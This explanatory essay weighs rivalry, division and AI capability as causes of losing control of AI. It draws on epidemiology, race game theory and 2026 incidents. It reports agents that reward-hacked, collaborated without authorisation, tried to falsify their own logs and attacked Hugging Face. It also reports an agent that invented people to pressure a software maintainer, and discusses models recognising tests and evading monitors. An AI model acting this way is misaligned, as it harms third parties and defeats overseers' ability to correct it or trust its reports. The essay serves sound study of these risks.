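# Do great-power rivalry and political division cause loss of control of AI, or does the technology itself?

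## What does it mean to call rivalry, division or capability the main cause?

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that shape their future. No society has yet experienced it. Politicians in Washington and Beijing now argue about it in public, and people who take the danger seriously disagree about its cause. Some blame the rivalry between great powers, which pushes each of them to hurry. Others blame domestic parties and factions that cannot agree on safeguards. Still others think very capable AI would escape control regardless of who built it or how fast. The cause matters because it affects whether a government should begin by negotiating with its rival, legislating, or keeping the technology from being built at all.

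### The terms of the dispute

The AI in question does not exist yet, or exists only in early forms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across nearly all fields. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, since AI systems that do AI research would help build their successors.

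Loss of control of AI can be sudden or gradual, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes both. In the sudden case, a single superintelligent system cooperates at first and then takes over. In the gradual case, people hand economic, political and social functions to AI systems until little remains for humans to decide. Gradual loss can happen without any system disobeying an order, as two examples from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's interview with The Economist illustrate. Human finance governs the lives of cows and chickens that have no idea finance exists, he said, and within ten years humans will probably stand in the same relation to a financial system run by AI (published in India by Hindustan Times as *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*). In the military, he said, the shift is already under way,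 with humans still pulling the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets (reported by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*).

Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intend. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill within set limits, but they broke those limits in pursuit of the score. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident among their evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it traced the attack to them,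 so this misalignment fell well short of loss of control.

In an AI race, each side speeds up because it fears the other will arrive first. The sides may be states or companies. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, though a recommendation on one side does not by itself make a race. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, and would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry.

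States that want only to be safe can still end up racing. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. An exchange in September 2026, recounted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, followed this pattern, with China alarmed by a lead that was proposed for the sake of safety. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. To make room for it, he wanted democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible. China's Foreign Ministry responded by complaining about "narratives of threat", and Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing regards calls to slow down as an American effort to assert technological dominance.

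Political division is conflict between parties or factions within a country that hinders shared decisions about AI. In the same month, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. Johnson replied that rushing regulations into law would lose the race to China. The dispute was between American parties, but Johnson's argument was about rivalry with China, which is one reason people easily confuse political division with great-power rivalry.

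### Distrust, technology, or the two together

Harari is the best-known advocate of the view that human distrust is the main danger, and *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing in March 2025, is its clearest statement. In it, he says that when he meets the people who lead AI development, he asks why they move so fast despite the risks. Almost all answer that they would rather go carefully, but that if they slowed down and their competitors did not, the most ruthless would win and dominate the world. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, the same people say they could.

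Harari calls this a paradox because experience suggests the opposite. Over thousands of years, humans have come to understand the craving for power and the forces that check it, and have learned to extend trust from bands of a few dozen people to nations of more than a billion. They have experience with only the first AI prototypes, which can already lie and manipulate. Harari adds that he counts a machine as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so designing it to be safe does not guarantee that it will stay safe. He concludes that humans can control AI if they work together but will lose control if they fight one another, so they should build trust before they build superintelligence.

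The answers to the two questions are only limited evidence, since Harari doesn't name the people he asked or say how many there were. The answers also don't strictly contradict each other. A developer may think its own AI only fairly safe and still prefer it to a rival's, because a rival's victory would also bring superintelligence, perhaps from a less careful developer. The larger gap is in Harari's conclusion, because he explains why distrust makes people hurry but offers hardly any argument that people who trusted one another could control a superintelligence. His comparison of AI to intelligent aliens who will land by 2030 weakens that conclusion, since united humans would still have to ask whether they could control the aliens.

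Elsewhere Harari's view is more mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that the main risk is that humans will lose control over the technology, and that they will be easy prey to it if they fight among themselves. At a conference that the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 covered in *歷史學家哈拉瑞：明知風險卻無人放慢腳步 AI競賽已近瘋狂* (2026), he asked for development to slow rather than stop, with systems resilient enough that people have time to find an error once it occurs. On this reading, AI itself is the source of the danger, and distrust takes away the time and cooperation people need to deal with it.

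Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider the technology itself the main cause. They think a careful developer without rivals would fare no better than a reckless one, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies. Amadori and colleagues call this kind of view "extinction doctrine". Its core claim is that developers are not on course to be able to control superintelligence by the time they build it, partly because they train systems by rewarding behavior and largely do not know why the systems behave as they do. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly distinguish rivalry from the technology when they list "AI race" as an environmental or structural source of risk and "rogue AIs" as an internal one.

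However, the words "by the time" mean that rivalry can still be a cause. If methods of control would arrive five years too late, then five more years would be enough to prevent the loss of control, and whatever takes those years away is partly to blame. The danger is independent of the race only under the stricter claim that no method would arrive in time at any realistic pace.

Some people agree with the extinction doctrine about how powerful superintelligence will be and how quickly it will arrive, but draw the opposite lesson because they assume its operators will be able to control it. They fear a rival with a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else, and this gives them a reason to race. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine and trace its split from the extinction doctrine to the assumption about control. They also describe a "replacement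 doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the existing order. These adherents do not expect rivalry or capability to lead to a catastrophe of this kind.

Rendall and colleagues supply the fullest recent case that rivalry and technology make each other worse. Their paper of October 2026 sets out three risks of a race to superintelligence between the United States and China:

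- **Being overtaken.** At most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the side that started the race.
- **War.** A race would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. It would also blur the balance of power, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, and two sides might each go to war expecting to win. A state that saw its rival close to a decisive advantage might even attack first, although Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt: policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons.
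- **Loss of control.** The superintelligence escapes its makers, and no state wins.

Past arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but loss of control is a new risk. The argument that a race causes it starts from the premise that developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they disregard its safety. A race therefore favours developers who cut corners, and it leaves less time, money and staff for work on misalignment. It also increases secrecy, makes joint safety research between the two countries harder, and gives programmers a reason to loosen restraints. Regulation can sometimes limit this pressure within a state, but there is no higher authority to impose it on the two powers. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

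A race does most harm if AI is difficult to control but more time and effort would help. Rushing would add little danger if control were easy or impossible, because extra care would be either largely unnecessary or useless. Between those extremes, the race and the technical problem each make the other more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues seem to think this is our situation, since they call none of their scenarios a foregone conclusion, but they do not estimate how much of the danger a race would add.

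### Why a "main cause" needs a comparison

Analysts told CBS News that mutual distrust could lead humanity to disaster "as much as the technology itself". This comparison assumes that the two causes can be weighed against each other. Epidemiologists have struggled with the same assumption for decades, because most diseases also result from several causes acting together.

*Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) uses phenylketonuria, a disorder that causes intellectual disability, to show why it is difficult to name a main cause. A person develops the disorder only if they have certain genes and also eat a diet high in phenylalanine, a component of protein. Nearly everyone eats such a diet but few people carry the genes, so genes account for virtually all the difference between those who fall ill and those who do not. Yet doctors prevent the disease by changing the diet, because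 they cannot change the genes. The main cause therefore depends on whether the question is why some people fall ill and others do not, in which case it is genes, or what to do about the disease, in which case it is diet.

Capability is a necessary condition for loss of control, because without highly capable AI there is nothing to lose control to. Rivalry and political division are risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely. Alcohol plays a similar role in breast cancer, another of Pearce and Vandenbroucke's examples. Drinking raises the risk, but most women who drink never develop the disease, and some people who don't drink do. Similarly, countries could race to build AI without losing control of it, and they could lose control even if they cooperated.

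To put a number on a risk factor, epidemiologists use the attributable fraction. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as the average risk in a population minus the risk among people without the factor, divided by the average risk. For AI there is only one world to observe, so the comparison has to run between that world as it is and an imagined one without the factor:

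share of the risk averted = (risk with the factor − risk without it) ÷ risk with the factor

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of losing control of AI is 40% in a race, 10% if all developers work under common rules, and 0% if nobody ever builds advanced AI. Replacing the race with common rules would avert 75% of the risk (30 ÷ 40), and never building advanced AI would avert 100%, so the two shares add up to 175%.

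The shares of loss of control attributed to different causes can correctly add up to more than 100%. Suppose the race goes ahead in a hundred histories, and forty of them end in loss of control. Common rules would have prevented thirty of the forty, and not building the technology would have prevented all forty. The thirty count towards both shares, because either change would have prevented them. Levine notes that the fractions for separate causes usually sum to more than 100% for this reason, and that assigning a case to one cause rather than another is often arbitrary.

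Now change only the middle figure, from 10% to 35%.

| Invented figures | Risk in a race | Risk under common rules | Risk if never built | Share averted by ending the race | Share averted by not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is fairly easy without a race | 40% | 10% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Control is hard even without a race | 40% | 35% | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |

The race's share falls from 75% to 12.5%, although the race is as dangerous as before. Two people can therefore agree about the present, including how likely it is to end badly, and still disagree about whether rivalry is the main cause, because they disagree about what would happen without rivalry, which neither has observed.

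The figure in the last column is always 100%, so it is not very informative. Levine gives a deliberately absurd example in which being over 15 years old counts as a risk factor for breast cancer. The attributable fraction could then be reported as 100%, but this would teach us nothing about the disease. "Advanced AI exists" is the same kind of factor. A broad definition can also inflate the share attributed to rivalry. If every form of commercial competition counted as part of the great-power race, the race would explain a great deal, which is a good reason to treat competition between states separately from competition between companies.

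A factor's share of the risk also means little until someone specifies how the factor would be removed. In Levine's example, eliminating obesity in a population through better diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from eliminating it through liposuction. "Ending the race" is just as vague. It might mean a treaty with inspections, an informal slowdown among companies, or one state winning so completely that the others give up, and there is no reason to expect the same remaining risk from all three. Delay makes the share even harder to calculate, because common rules might lower the risk of catastrophe each year but make the dangerous period last longer.

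No single state can make sure that nobody builds advanced AI, so "never building it" would require a lasting ban, which depends on the cooperation that Harari says is lacking. A person who blames the technology entirely might still have to begin by addressing the rivalry, much as doctors treat some genetic diseases through diet.

Measuring the effect of political division requires separately comparing a divided country with one whose parties agree, while holding the rivalry abroad constant. Division may have part of its effect through the rivalry, for instance if a divided legislature cannot ratify a treaty that would have ended the race. A catastrophe that followed would count towards both the share attributed to division and the share attributed to rivalry.

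Any claim about the main cause therefore depends on the baseline risk and on how much rivalry and division add to it. The baseline is the chance of losing control that would remain if developers built advanced AI under common rules and without hurry. In the invented example, the baseline is either 10%, with the race adding 30 percentage points, or 35%, with the race adding 5.

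## Would advanced AI be hard to control even without rivals?

Researchers have a fairly detailed account of how a developer could lose control of advanced AI even if it had no competitors, had no deadline and wanted to be careful. Several incidents in 2026 allow a partial check of that account.

### How a careful developer could fail

An AI system acquires its goals through training, not from code that developers write line by line. In reinforcement learning, developers let the system attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust it so that whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. A "goal" here means the outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards, and does not imply that the system feels or wants anything.

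The first difficulty is that a developer can reward only what a grader measures, so a system can sometimes earn the reward without doing the work the developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that, a decade ago, learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing a boat race. In a recent case, OpenAI told an agent to recreate a piece of software, and the agent got hold of the original, handed in a copy and received a high reward. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that every leading model it checked for cheating cheated, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*.

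Harder tasks make reward hacking worse. Suppose a share *h* of attempts succeeds honestly and a share *c* succeeds through cheating that the grader misses. Then:

share of rewards that go to cheating = c ÷ (c + h)

In a hypothetical example, if an AI system succeeds honestly in 30% of its attempts at a task and by cheating in 1%, about 3% of its rewards come from cheating. If the task is harder and only 0.1% of attempts succeed honestly, the same rate of cheating produces about 91% of the rewards. If the task is impossible, all the rewards come from cheating, so the system learns only how to cheat. A patient developer would also need hard tasks to train a very capable system, but it would have more time to find the cheats and remove the broken tasks.

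Even with a perfect grader, a system could learn any of several goals, because many goals lead to the same behaviour in training. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims only for a high score will both do helpful work as long as that earns the score. The developer can tell them apart only when circumstances change. OpenAI may have seen an example of this. It trains some models to work together on shared tasks using a tool it provides. In rare cases, agents without the tool found their own ways to collaborate, which OpenAI believes was a result of the joint training. A model that had learned to cooperate with its teammates would have behaved the same as one that had learned to cooperate with any agent it could reach, as long as they met only teammates.

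Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, and shutdown usually gets in the way. An AI system might therefore gather resources and resist shutdown even if it does not value power or survival for their own sake. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. The argument is weak for small, well-defined tasks, since a system correcting the spelling in a letter gains little from more computing power. It is stronger for open-ended or impossible tasks, where more access would never stop being useful.

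A developer worried about all this would test the system before relying on it, but a capable system may be able to detect the test. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that researchers have found AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer sees a 20% chance that its system is badly misaligned. A well-aligned system always passes the test, while a misaligned one that does not detect the test passes 10% of the time.

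| Invented figures | Chance that a misaligned system passes | Suspicion before the test | Suspicion after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never recognises the test | 10% | 20% | about 2% |
| It recognises the test 90% of the time and then behaves well | 91% | 20% | about 19% |

In the lower row, the developer learns almost nothing when the system passes the test. Extra time helps little if the developer spends it on more tests with the same flaw. It would need other kinds of evidence, for instance from monitoring the system's ordinary work or reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they act.

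### The attack on Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of most of these problems occurring together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it from work done inside OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

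OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which AI systems try to exploit specified weaknesses in software, and intended the agents to work alone. The test's designers had unintentionally included many tasks that had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

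On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined what became an unauthorised message board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. Around 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

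Most of the agents already had the answers to their tasks by then, having found a way to work them out without doing what the test required. They kept going because they had read a description of the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. They looked for ways to get past this check, and even researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small experiments. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the agents' methods, so the attack could not have raised any score. The agents had reasoned at length about how OpenAI was testing them, and their wrong conclusion made them more dangerous.

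The agents' behavior also partly fits the prediction about resources. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others joined experiments that put their own results at risk to produce information for everyone. Taking that risk doesn't look like self-preservation, since an agent that cared only about its own score would have avoided it.

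The agents did not all behave alike. Some read the message board and refused to take part, one of them because it judged the activity "clearly unethical". Another stopped because Hugging Face lay outside its task, then resumed after a fellow agent posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's training had evidently given the agents some restraint, but it failed in some copies. When a developer runs tens of thousands of copies, a small fraction of them can still do the damage.

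People at Hugging Face found the agent's behavior less menacing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while it explored what it could do. He may well be right, but the argument about reward hacking holds even without malice, as long as a system pursues a score by means its developer would have forbidden.

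The evidence has several weaknesses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and had the right to redact what they published. The scope of their investigation did not include the models' training, so the explanation of where the behaviour came from is OpenAI's. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they had the message board itself, but their account of why the agents acted is less reliable.

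### Similar behaviour in a government test

AISI discovered its own case on 28 July. To compare two simulated computer networks, it had set agents a hacking challenge and run it 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into publicly used software and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

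Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These percentages would not hold in other settings. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent because some later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also gave the agents internet access and turned off the misuse filters to measure the most the models could do.

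As at OpenAI, the difficulty of the task played a part. A mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI had not forbidden deception either, because it had assumed that models with safety training did not need such instructions.

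AISI could not establish when the agent was treating its targets as real and when as part of a fictional exercise, and calls the evidence so far mixed. People usually worry that a system that can recognize tests will behave better in them than in real use. In this incident, the agent might instead have done to real people what it would have done only to invented ones. If so, the incident is weaker evidence of a disposition to deceive, but it also shows that an agent can harm people because it mistakes a real situation for an exercise.

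The two cases are not isolated. The Decoder reports that METR has listed 44 cases in which leading companies' agents faked their results, escaped from a test or did things their users had not wanted. According to *Are we losing control of AI?* in The Straits Times, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own testing after the attack on Hugging Face and found breaches they had not known about. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 of the institute's scale for loss of control. It leaves open whether the leading companies had crossed a common threshold of capability. Problems at several companies are hard to blame on one careless team, though the companies train their models in broadly similar ways and could share a mistake.

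### How much ordinary safeguards could do

Much of the evidence that AI is controllable comes from the same incidents. OpenAI had run its tests without many of the protections in its public products. It later built an evaluation of how often a model would compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could cut that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

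Both findings come from the company whose conduct is in question, and it made them with hindsight. Still, the reduction is large. If it had applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained. Those seven might never have found one another, or one of them might have managed alone, and the ratio alone is not enough to tell which. This kind of monitoring also depends on models continuing to write what they are about to do in a form that people or other AI systems can follow.

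Several sceptics conclude that people are the weak point. MK's *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), a Russian summary of a Guardian article, collects some of their views. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, blamed the break-in on poor human supervision and an enormous amount of computing power. Alan Woodward, who works on computer security at the University of Surrey, said that AI is a tool and that it is people who need to be controlled. Dario Amodei had warned that a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, could not see how this would happen without blatant negligence by the developers. He also cited AISI's finding that one of Anthropic's Mythos models could break into only small, weakly defended systems on its own.

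Marcus's objection works well against Amodei's timetable but less well against the broader worry, because AISI measured what a model could do at the time and Amodei was talking about later models. Negligence does not replace the technical explanation either, because a tool that needs constant supervision to keep it from attacking strangers is already harder to control than most. Woodward's point is about who is responsible, and it does not explain how developers could control such a tool.

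Off switches can also fail for ordinary reasons. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's digest of the month's news, reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Nothing in the account suggests that the model had interfered with the switch. Because engineers could still stop the model, this was a safety failure rather than a loss of control.

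### Yudkowsky and Soares's case that any builder would fail

Yudkowsky and Soares claim far more than that control is difficult. Their argument covers any superintelligence built with methods at all like the present ones, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they can neither choose nor inspect the goals that result.
2. Those goals will bear only a loose relation to what the developers rewarded. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and it ended up with people who enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy.
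3. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the world's matter and energy that leave no room for humans.
4. It would be able to defeat any human attempt to stop it.
5. The developers would get no second try, because they could not really test their methods of control until they had built a system able to defeat them.

No step in this argument depends on rivals. A developer with no competitors would have more time, but would need to use it to discover a different way of making AI, or at least a way to read and set a system's goals. On this argument, control may be possible in principle, but caution would not be enough without that knowledge.

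Before the recent incidents, the evidence supported some of these steps much better than others. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Rose Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in how developers specify their goals, and strong conceptual arguments that misaligned systems would seek power. But she knew of no public example of a system that had done so. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the risk was large or that it did not exist.

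The attack on Hugging Face partly fills that gap. Agents took credentials and control of servers that no human had given them, and some did so because the access might be useful later. But they were seeking a test score, and OpenAI attributes their conduct to habits from training and the pressure of unsolvable tasks. It does not suggest that they had an ambition that would have outlasted the test. There is now good evidence that training produces goals developers did not choose, but much less that those goals will be so foreign that humans have no place in them. The agents that refused to join the attack had learned some recognisably human norms, though unreliably.

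The idea that a superintelligence would always win has attracted the most criticism. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out one alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. They argue that people will not hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They also argue that ordinary measures such as monitoring and restricted access can limit the damage from systems that misbehave.

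The 2026 incidents give this view mixed support. The agents at OpenAI gained access without anyone granting it, so human caution about handing over decisions would not have been enough. But OpenAI had left off protections much like the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Their case is most persuasive for systems somewhat more capable than today's. It depends on whether the people and software monitoring an AI can keep up with it, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they could keep up with a superintelligence.

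Others doubt that systems will become so powerful so fast. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, acknowledge critics of the intelligence explosion, the idea that AI could improve itself in ever-faster cycles. Some of these critics point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. According to a UK government paper on scenarios for 2030, AI would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off to threaten humanity's existence. The paper says that many experts thought this highly unlikely, but that the evidence could not rule it out. In July 2026 the agents outpaced OpenAI's safeguards for several days and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. They did not avoid being switched off once OpenAI understood what was happening.

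Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Guardian that forecasts of extinction are unscientific because they can be neither proved nor disproved. She was commenting on estimates like that of Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Her criticism of the number is fair, since no experiment could check it, but it would apply equally to a confident forecast that AI will remain under control. It applies less to the reasoning behind the estimate, because researchers can and do test whether models cheat, recognise tests or seek access.

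GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* objects that accounts of how AI would end civilisation are vague, while the dangers that can be described, such as waves of hacking, are crises humanity would survive. Vagueness alone is not a strong objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who would reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. But the analogy assumes that skill alone decides the contest, and in the real world the less skilled side may control the power plants and data centres.

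GZERO Media also points out that AI companies profit when people believe their products are immensely powerful, particularly companies preparing to sell shares. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, a commentary for the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Such interests are a reason to check a warning, but they don't make it false. AISI, which has no models to sell, observed some of the same behaviour.

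The premise that there will be no second try is the hardest to assess. OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot", which implies that developers can learn from failures while they are still survivable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes the risks as something humanity can plan for and defeat, though he runs an AI company and could hardly do so if he believed otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares think that lessons from weak systems may not carry over to one strong enough to defeat humanity. A system that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until it no longer had to, which gives their view some support. OpenAI also concedes that future incidents may not resemble this one.

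Loss of control might also be partial and temporary. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez compare AI to a domesticated animal that has escaped and become worse than wild. They write that printing also seemed to become feral during the Reformation, until states tamed it and used it for their own ends. They think people can still stop this process if they notice it early, but that clumsy attempts at control can make it worse. The comparison with printing is only partly reassuring because a printing press, unlike an AI agent, cannot act by itself.

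There is therefore strong evidence that advanced AI is hard to control, but fairly weak evidence that every possible builder would fail to control it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works only if all five of its steps hold. Incidents with present systems provide evidence mainly about the first two steps, and nobody can observe a superintelligence winning before one exists.

### Capability or haste?

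All the models in these incidents came from companies that were competing with one another, so the incidents cannot show what would have happened at a developer with no rivals. Finding out would require comparing equally capable models from hurried and unhurried developers on the same tasks. Every frontier developer has competitors, so there are no models from unhurried developers to compare.

OpenAI seems to have been careless in ways that more time might have prevented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings in the weeks before the breach. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand the significance of those messages, and the company restarted the tests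 after repairs. Its monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

It is unclear whether competition caused those lapses. Warnings also get lost between teams in organisations that are in no hurry. OpenAI left some protections off to measure the models' full capabilities, which an unhurried developer would also need to know. AISI, which has no competitors, did the same. It admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A government tester can therefore fall behind without a commercial rival, although companies set the pace of development that AISI was trying to match.

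Of the problems described here, reward hacking is the least due to haste. The boat-racing agent did it in a simple game ten years ago, long before the present race could have been the cause. In 2026 OpenAI, by then with far more money and staff, was still accidentally rewarding cheating. It found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Working more slowly might have let OpenAI catch this earlier, but nobody yet knows how to train a very capable system so that it doesn't reward hack.

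Haste is a more likely explanation for how cheating on a test grew into an attack on another company. Monitoring, a check for impossible tasks and a proper response to the signs in May could each have stopped the escalation, and a developer without rivals would have had less reason to delay them. These precautions work when people can still read an agent's plans and undo its mistakes. With more capable systems, a developer could take all these precautions and still be unable to tell whether the system was aligned or had only recognised that it was being tested.

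## Why would a race lead rivals to accept more danger, and when would fear stop them?

Game theorists study the effects of competition without relying on past incidents. They imagine rational rivals who know that haste is dangerous and would all suffer in a disaster, and ask whether they would hurry anyway. To answer this, they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change on its own. In some of these games the players race despite the danger, and in others they hold back. The result depends on a few assumptions, and people who argue about the real race disagree about most of them.

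### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams, which could be companies or states, trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* that reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

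A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival's win. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader's safety follows in four steps:

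1. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the follower accepts defeat, the follower can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.
2. To win instead, the follower has to make up the gap by dropping precautions, so its own safety can be at most *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth *s* − *d* to it.
3. The follower accepts defeat as long as *s* − *d* is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1.

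The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *d*/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60% risk of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, which would be worth the same to it as losing. Disaster is the more likely outcome, even though both teams would prefer a safe win by either side.

To get an average risk, Armstrong and colleagues let each team's capability fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *m* with equal probability. Small leads are then more common than large ones: a lead of *d* has probability density 2(*m* − *d*)/*m*². Multiplying this by the risk at each lead and adding up over all leads from 0 to *e*, beyond which the leader is completely safe, gives:

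average risk = *e*/*m* − *e*²/(3*m*²), for *e* up to *m*

The maximum *m* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution gains 1 point of score, whatever *m* is. If *m* is 1, that point equals the whole gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If *m* is 4, it is only a quarter of that gap, and the average lead of 1.33 is enough for the leader to be completely safe.

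With two teams and the highest enmity (*e* = 1), the average risk is about 67% when *m* is 1 and about 23% when *m* is 4. Halving the enmity to 0.5 while *m* stays at 1 lowers the risk to about 42%. Adding teams raises the risk. When *e* is 1 and *m* is 4, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for any number of teams gives a risk of about 45% with five teams, compared with about 23% with two.

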